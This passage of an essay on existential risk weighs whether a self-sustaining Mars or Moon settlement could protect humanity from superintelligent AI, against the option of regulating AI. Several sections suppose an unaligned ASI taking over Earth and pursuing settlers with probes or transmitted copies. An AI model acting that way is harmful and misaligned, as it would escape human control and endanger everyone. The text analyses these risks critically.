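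Their main new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

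Superintelligence could also take longer to arrive. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than before, but he treats whether superintelligence would quickly follow as a separate question. Automated researchers would still need computing power for their experiments, and a shortage could stop progress from accelerating. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections based on METR's benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. For tasks that AI completes with an 80 per cent success rate, the projected lengths are 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times Google's. Garrett's date of 2040 therefore remains possible, but it is no longer early.

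### The space timetable in late 2026

Space agencies and companies have also made progress, but they are still working on transport. These are the main recent steps and current targets:

| Step | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Four astronauts fly around the Moon (Artemis II) | April 2026 | Done |
| Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, reaches orbit | September 2026 | Done |
| First launch for NASA's Moon base, without a crew | End of 2026 | NASA's target |
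| Astronauts practise docking with lunar landers in Earth orbit (Artemis III) | Summer 2027 | NASA's target |
| Astronauts land on the Moon (Artemis IV) | 2028 | NASA's target |
| Starship lands on the Moon | Late 2028 | Musk's hope |
| Starship lands on Mars without a crew | 2031–2032 | Musk's hope |
| City on the Moon | By about 2036 | Musk's estimate |
| City on Mars | After 2046 | Musk's estimate |

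ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo's urgency to build a moon base* (2026) gives NASA's dates and describes a race with China to land astronauts. Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) gives Musk's dates. In February, Musk said that SpaceX would build a city on the Moon first because it would take less time.

Starship's first orbital flight delivered satellites, but SpaceX cut it short for safety reasons, according to Scripps News' *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). In November the company launched a 22-hour test and called off its attempt to catch the returning booster, as *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* reports. To reach Mars with a heavy load, a Starship would first have to refuel in orbit from other Starships. Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing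 between Starship and Mars* (2026) describes this as moving hundreds of tonnes of supercold methane and oxygen between two spacecraft. SpaceX had not attempted such a transfer by August 2026, although it had moved several tonnes of oxygen between tanks inside one ship.

Musk's dates also tend to slip. In 2017 he aimed to land cargo on Mars in 2022. In July 2026 he planned to have people on Mars within five years and thousands there within 10 to 12, according to TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图* (2026). By December he expected the first landing, with nobody aboard, to be five or six years away.

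Musk has said that the Moon city would be self-sufficient. Folk (2026), in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*, reports that he hopes to take up to tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years, a figure he admitted was outrageous when only about a dozen people have ever been there. Even if they all arrived on time, they would have to learn to live without deliveries from Earth.

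### How long regulation would have to hold

If A is the year in which ASI would arrive without regulation and S the year in which a settlement becomes self-sustaining, regulation has to delay ASI by at least

d = S − A

years for the settlement to be ready in time. With ASI in 2040 and a settlement in 2100, d is 60 years. The year 2100 is a reasonable example: counting Musk's 40 to 100 years from a first landing in 2031 gives a date between 2071 and 2131. Other dates change the result a great deal:

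| ASI without regulation | Settlement in 2036 | Settlement in 2046 | Settlement in 2100 | Settlement in 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 8 years | 18 years | 72 years | 172 years |
| 2040 | None | 6 years | 60 years | 160 years |
| 2060 | None | None | 40 years | 140 years |

The length of the delay depends mostly on the settlement date, because that date is much less certain than the date of ASI. If Musk's Moon city became self-sufficient on schedule, little or no delay would be necessary. If settlement takes centuries, as Garrett thinks possible, the delay would be long for any plausible date of ASI. All of these figures assume that an ASI on Earth could not reach the settlement.

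Regulation also has to last for the entire delay. If it had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 60 years would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent. If the annual chance of collapse were 5 per cent, its chance of lasting that long would be only about 5 per cent. For comparison, Anthropic has delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). A 60-year delay would be more than 1,500 times as long as that waiting period.

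This makes settlement a poor substitute for regulation. The settlement would not be ready until 2100, so regulation would have to provide all the protection against ASI until then, and Earth would be lost if the rules failed before that. The settlement would help only if the rules failed after 2100, and a government that had already kept ASI away for 60 years would have less need of it.

### AI as a tool for building the settlement

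Garrett remarks that AI is likely to be a key tool for the breakthroughs that settlement requires. If so, slowing AI could also slow the settlement. Suppose that every year of delay to ASI sets the settlement back by k years. Regulation would then have to hold for

d = (S − A) ÷ (1 − k)

years, where S is now the settlement date without regulation. In the example with 2040 and 2100, the delay is 60 years if k is 0, 80 years if k is 0.25, and 120 years if k is 0.5, in which case both ASI and the settlement arrive in 2160. If k is 1, the settlement recedes as fast as ASI does and is never ready first.

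The value of k depends on which kinds of AI the rules slow down. Robots are central to Musk's plan. Jim Cantrell, an early member of SpaceX's team, told Zimmerman that they would build the settlement before people arrived. But those robots don't need to be superintelligent. Metzger thinks that robots with a lizard's level of perception and movement can run a carefully arranged factory, and that a mouse's ability to learn would help them cope with messier surroundings. Rules like Aguirre's, which would prohibit superintelligence while managing less dangerous systems, could therefore leave most of this work unaffected and keep k low. A halt to all advanced AI would make k higher.

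AI that can do research as well as the best scientists might solve many of the settlement's engineering problems, but developers could also use it to build ASI. It would probably speed up ASI more than settlement, because better designs would not shorten the 26 months between opportunities to fly to Mars, and doctors would still need about twenty years to see whether children born there grow up healthy. If Lifland and colleagues are right that this kind of AI will arrive in 2027, it will exist several years before Musk expects even an empty Starship to land on Mars.

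## Which dangers a second planet would protect against

Garrett expects that if Mars has a self-sustaining settlement before anyone builds an ASI, the settlers will survive a disaster that destroys Earth. Other advocates of settlement have hoped for the same, but most had different disasters in mind, and a second planet protects much better against some disasters than others.

### What other advocates feared

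In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring" to stay alive, because he thought impacts from space would eventually threaten every planetary society. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, quotes the remark about spacefaring alongside Sagan's account of a different danger, the "time of perils", when a civilisation's technology becomes powerful enough to destroy it. Sagan wrote that the civilisations that survive their own technology "place limits on what may and what must not be done", which is closer to regulation than to settlement.

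The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott also wanted humanity to settle space to improve its prospects, but he did not name any danger. In a 1993 paper in *Nature*, he assumed that humans are not living at a special moment in their species' history. There is then a 95 per cent chance that the present falls in the middle 95 per cent of humanity's lifespan, in which case humanity's future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For a species 200,000 years old, that means between about 5,100 years and 7.8 million years. The estimate does not show whether the eventual cause of extinction would strike one planet or several.

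Stephen Hawking's list was closer to Garrett's. He feared a supervirus, a malevolent AI or a nuclear war, according to an Economist article quoted in *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog. Elon Musk originally had world war, an asteroid strike and the collapse of civilisation in mind, according to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023). In 2025 he spoke more vaguely of settlement as insurance in case "something terrible happens to Earth" (UnHerd, 2025).

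In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, the astronomers Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) make the most general claim, that the risk of extinction falls as a species spreads. They were answering the suggestion that the Galaxy is silent because civilisations destroy themselves. A self-sufficient colony on the Moon or Mars would protect a species from climate change, impacts and war on its home planet. Reaching a nearby star would add protection from interplanetary war and from a catastrophe involving its own star. Once the species occupied much of the Galaxy, even supernovae and gamma-ray bursts could not wipe it out. Some colonies might still die, but the species would keep expanding if it founded new ones faster than it lost them.

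### A test with two planets

All of these arguments rely on one planet surviving whatever destroys the other. Some illustrative numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that each of two planets has a 10 per cent chance per century of losing everyone who lives there. If the causes are independent, the chance of losing both in the same century is

0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent

Now suppose that 9 of the 10 percentage points come from a common-cause risk, a danger that would strike both planets together. Each planet's own chance of loss is still 10 per cent, but the chance of losing both is

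0.09 + (0.91 × 0.011²) ≈ 9 per cent

Here 0.011 is each planet's chance of falling to some danger of its own in a century when the shared disaster does not happen. The second planet removes nine-tenths of the risk of extinction in the first case and only about a tenth in the second. Further planets would not change this much:

| Settled planets | Extinction risk per century, independent causes | Extinction risk per century, 9 points shared |
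|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 2 | 1 per cent | About 9 per cent |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | About 9 per cent |

Many real dangers fall between these extremes. If 5 of the 10 percentage points came from dangers that would strike both planets, the risk of losing both would be about 5 per cent. How much a second planet protects against a particular danger therefore depends on how likely that danger is to reach the settlement as well as Earth.

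### Asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war

Asteroids are the clearest case for settlement, because a large impact on Earth would not make one on Mars any more likely. But the danger is small. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), the astronomer Milan Ćirković, a strong supporter of settlement, gives the traditional estimate of the risk of human extinction from an impact as about one in 100 million per year, or one in a million per century.

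Thorstad cites Toby Ord's estimates that existential risk over the next century is one in six from all sources and one in 10,000 from all natural dangers together, including supervolcanoes and natural diseases. If a settlement removed the natural dangers completely, the total risk would fall from 16.67 to 16.66 per cent.

A natural pandemic would also have trouble reaching Mars. The journey takes months, so infected passengers would probably fall ill on the way, and Practical Ethics describes spacecraft as natural quarantines. An engineered pandemic is more likely to be a common-cause risk. Its makers could choose a pathogen that is slow to cause symptoms, or send its genetic sequence by radio to an accomplice with a laboratory on Mars. Thorstad doubts that a group able to kill everyone on Earth would fail to get its pathogen to the other planets.

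Whether a settlement on Mars would survive a nuclear war on Earth depends on politics. The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2019), in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, points out that such a war need not spread to Mars. A neutral settlement would probably be safe. But if the settlement belonged to one of the warring states, the other side might fire a few warheads at it, and a sealed habitat would be easy to destroy.

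This gives Garrett's proposal some support. If military AI dragged Earth's states into a nuclear war, as he fears, settlers on another planet who stayed out of it could survive and later repopulate Earth. A second planet would be much less useful against a takeover by an ASI.

### Whether an ASI would follow

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that disease, war and tyranny are somewhat correlated between planets, meaning that if one planet suffers them, the others are more likely to as well. He considers unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, to be "almost completely correlated". If he is right, nearly all of the risk from ASI counts as shared risk in the calculation. Thorstad likewise finds it hard to imagine that a machine controlling all life on Earth would be unable to deal with "a few stubborn Martian colonists".

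Rendall disagrees in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post on the EA Forum. An AI can travel between planets as data, but only if somebody at the other end receives it. He expects some groups to leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and to cut off contact once they arrive. Some might use an ASI of their own to keep messages out, while others might give up modern technology altogether. Their controls would not be perfect, since even the totalitarian states of the twentieth century could not stop people from listening to foreign radio. But only a few settlements would have to succeed for humanity to survive.

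One reader replied that an ASI would not need a receiver because it could send a probe to kill the settlers, which would be far easier than sending the settlers had been. Rendall answered that an ASI would need strange motives to hunt down isolated settlers, and that defenders who saw a probe coming would have an advantage over such a distant attacker. Another reader objected that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years, and that habitats there would be more fragile than Earth. An ASI that wanted every available resource for computing would have the same reason to destroy a remote settlement as to destroy people on Earth.

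Rendall's argument is stronger for settlements around distant stars than for Mars. Settlers on Mars could not give up modern technology, because they would need machines to breathe. If they relied on an ASI to guard them, they would have to control it, which Earth had just failed to do. Having many settlements would also help less than it seems, because they would all face the same attacker, and an ASI that could defeat one could probably defeat the rest. If each of ten settlements had an independent 10 per cent chance of holding out, the chance that at least one survived would be about 65 per cent, but the shared threat would make it lower.

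Wright and colleagues consider a similar threat, self-replicating machines that try to rid the Galaxy of life. They argue that the machines would take so long to cross the Galaxy that colonies on the far side would have millions of years to improve their technology. Settlers on Mars would have only months, so spreading out may reduce the risk of extinction for a species that occupies much of the Galaxy but do little to protect one that occupies two neighbouring planets.

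Musk heard a version of this objection from Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, whom he met at a conference in 2012. Musk showed him SpaceX's factory and explained why he wanted to reach Mars, and Isaacson writes that Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of dangers. The investor Peter Thiel later gave a more pointed account to Ross Douthat of The New York Times, which the blog post *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025) reproduces. In Thiel's version, each man claimed to be working on the most important project in the world, until Hassabis said "my A.I. will be able to follow you to Mars" and Musk went quiet.

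Thiel called this the "rough conversation", so the exact words may not be Hassabis's. But before Thiel's interview, Inquirer Technology's *Elon Musk got warning AI could destroy Mars colony* (2023) had reported that Hassabis told Musk his plan would not work because of AI. Thiel also claimed that Musk stopped believing in Mars as a political project in 2024, partly because he realised that "woke AI" and a socialist government would follow him there. That worry is about political independence, which settlers could lose and still survive. In 2026, however, Musk was still giving dates for a city on Mars.

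### Refuges on Earth

A refuge where some people could survive a global catastrophe could be on Earth instead of another planet. A Practical Ethics post notes that refuges here would cost little compared with settling Mars, although experts disagree about how well they would work. Mars would be better isolated, because communication delays would limit the spread of dangerous information and an attacker would need interplanetary weapons. A base on the Moon would have nearly the same advantages. The post concludes that refuges in space are a sensible idea but may not be the best way to spend the money.

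In Arbital's *Establishing a permanent off-Earth colony would be a useful way to mitigate*, Robert Wiblin thinks that people could get something similarly valuable on Earth for a fraction of the price, and Paul Crowley proposes comparing a settlement with a system of shelters on Earth that has the same budget. This comparison is fair, and it favours Earth for most disasters. After a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, Earth would probably still have breathable air, water and normal gravity. People who survived a nuclear winter in a bunker could eventually go outside, while settlers on Mars would always need a spacesuit to do so.

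Settlement protects better against dangers that nobody has thought of. One contributor to the Arbital discussion compares it to a second computer server. Engineers can make a single server very reliable but may overlook whatever eventually breaks it. Shelters on Earth share an atmosphere and are within reach of the same enemies, so an unforeseen disaster is more likely to destroy them all. Gottlieb adds that some measures on Earth protect against only one danger. An asteroid detection system doesn't help in a pandemic, for example, while distance from Earth helps against both asteroids and pandemics.

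The two projects also need much of the same technology, which makes the choice between them less stark. A sealed habitat that could keep people alive on Mars for decades would make an excellent refuge on Earth, and engineers could test it here first. Neither a refuge nor a colony would be much use against an ASI. Another contributor to the Arbital discussion also thought an off-Earth colony would be almost useless for that purpose.

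### New conflicts between planets

Some critics believe settlement would make extinction more likely. Émile Torres, in an essay excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint*, predicts that people on different worlds would develop separate cultures, governments and eventually species, and find it increasingly hard to understand one another's intentions. They would also have highly destructive weapons, including lasers and redirected asteroids. Torres drew on *Dark Skies*, a book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who compares the settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". Deudney thinks beam weapons might cross the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles now cross the Earth.

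Ćirković replies to Torres that human aggression and territoriality come from natural selection, so he expects descendants who no longer evolve biologically to lose them. He also argues that war between stars would be extremely difficult logistically and that the defenders would have an overwhelming advantage. An attacker seeking resources would do better to take them from one of the billions of undefended stars. Finally, he objects that if diversity inevitably leads to war, as Torres's argument implies, governments would have to suppress it on Earth as well, and he holds that attempts to impose uniformity have caused the worst atrocities in history.

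His point about diversity is a good one, but the others do little to support settling Mars. The first settlers would be ordinary humans, with the usual motives for fighting. Neighbouring planets are too close together for distance to protect them as it protects stars, and Ćirković treats delays of minutes or hours within the solar system as trivial. His answer in *The nutshell kings* (2022) does apply to Mars. He argues that humans already have weapons that could destroy their only habitat, and will remain exposed to them for as long as they live on one planet.

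The two-planet calculation shows how much new danger a settlement could create and still be worthwhile. If the existing risks are independent, a second planet lowers the chance of extinction by 9 percentage points per century, so it would help even if war between the planets added several points. If both planets share 9 of the 10 points of risk, the benefit is only about 1 point, and about a 1% chance per century of a war that destroyed both would cancel it.

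Technology for deflecting asteroids could protect settlers from natural impacts, but it could also give either planet a weapon against the other. Thorstad cites Ord's concern that such technology is more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it, because people would also use the technology for mining and war. Settlers would have good reasons to develop it, since asteroids contain water and metals.

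Rendall suggests that distance would remove many of the reasons for war. He assumes that Bolivia and Bhutan do not fight because they have so little to do with each other. A self-sustaining settlement could also choose to have little to do with Earth. But it could not then do everything Garrett wants, because settlers who test AI for Earth and study its mistakes need to stay in contact with Earth.

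### Whether the danger would pass

Sagan hoped that a civilisation could get through its time of perils and be fairly safe afterwards. Thorstad doubts that settlement would bring humanity to that point. In the simplest model he uses, humanity has the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and the number of further centuries it can expect is

(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, people could expect four more centuries, and at 0.1 per cent they could expect 999. A very long future therefore requires a very low risk. With the illustrative figures used earlier, people on one planet could expect 9 more centuries. A second planet would raise this to 99 if the two planets' risks were independent, but only to about 10 if they were mostly shared.

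Thorstad accepts that settlement could greatly reduce natural dangers and might help with climate change. He argues that this is not enough, because people who believe existential risk is high mostly fear engineered pandemics and AI. He grants that descendants spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a disaster approaching from another star. But spreading that far would take many millennia, and at a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity would have about an 11 per cent chance of surviving the first thousand years.

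For this reason, some people reverse Garrett's order of events. *Charting the precipice* describes a view, fairly common among those who worry about AI, in which humanity first builds a powerful AI that shares its aims, and that AI then deals with the other dangers and makes expansion beyond Earth possible. Thorstad leaves open whether AI could end the time of perils in this way. If it could, humanity would mostly settle other planets after becoming safe from AI. Settlement might still protect people from later dangers, but it would come too late to protect them from the first ASI.

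### Whether survival justifies colonising Mars

Even a settlement that reduced the risk of extinction would have drawbacks besides its expense. The philosopher Ian Stoner argues that humans should not colonise Mars because doing so would damage an object of great scientific interest. He thinks invasive research is permissible only if it has no adequate alternative and does not threaten what makes the object valuable.

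Gottlieb answers with a thought experiment. Archaeologists discover a new pyramid at Giza containing a vial that offers the best chance of curing cancer, but they can reach it only by destroying the pyramid. Gottlieb thinks most people would let them do it, even if the cure would probably fail. Cancer does not threaten humanity with extinction, so if a possible cure justifies destroying the pyramid, the survival of the species should justify damaging Mars. He thinks this holds even if Mars turns out to be a poor refuge, as long as it helps people reach a better one.

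This argument shows at most that colonising Mars is permissible. Gottlieb acknowledges that establishing a duty to do it would require much more argument. Philosophers would have to explain why humanity must ensure its long-term survival, which is difficult when the people who would benefit do not yet exist. They would also have to weigh settlement against other obligations and decide how much of the burden falls on people alive today. Gottlieb sees a case for starting early, because a society that waited until it spotted an asteroid on a collision course might not finish in time.

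A duty to settle Mars would also depend on how settlement compares with other ways of protecting humanity. Gottlieb says the comparison should ideally weigh all the costs and benefits of settlement against those of projects such as reducing nuclear arsenals. Settlement might compare well if the main danger were an asteroid, although deflection and shelters would be strong alternatives. If the main danger is an ASI that could reach Mars, governments would probably do more good by spending the same money on keeping AI under control.
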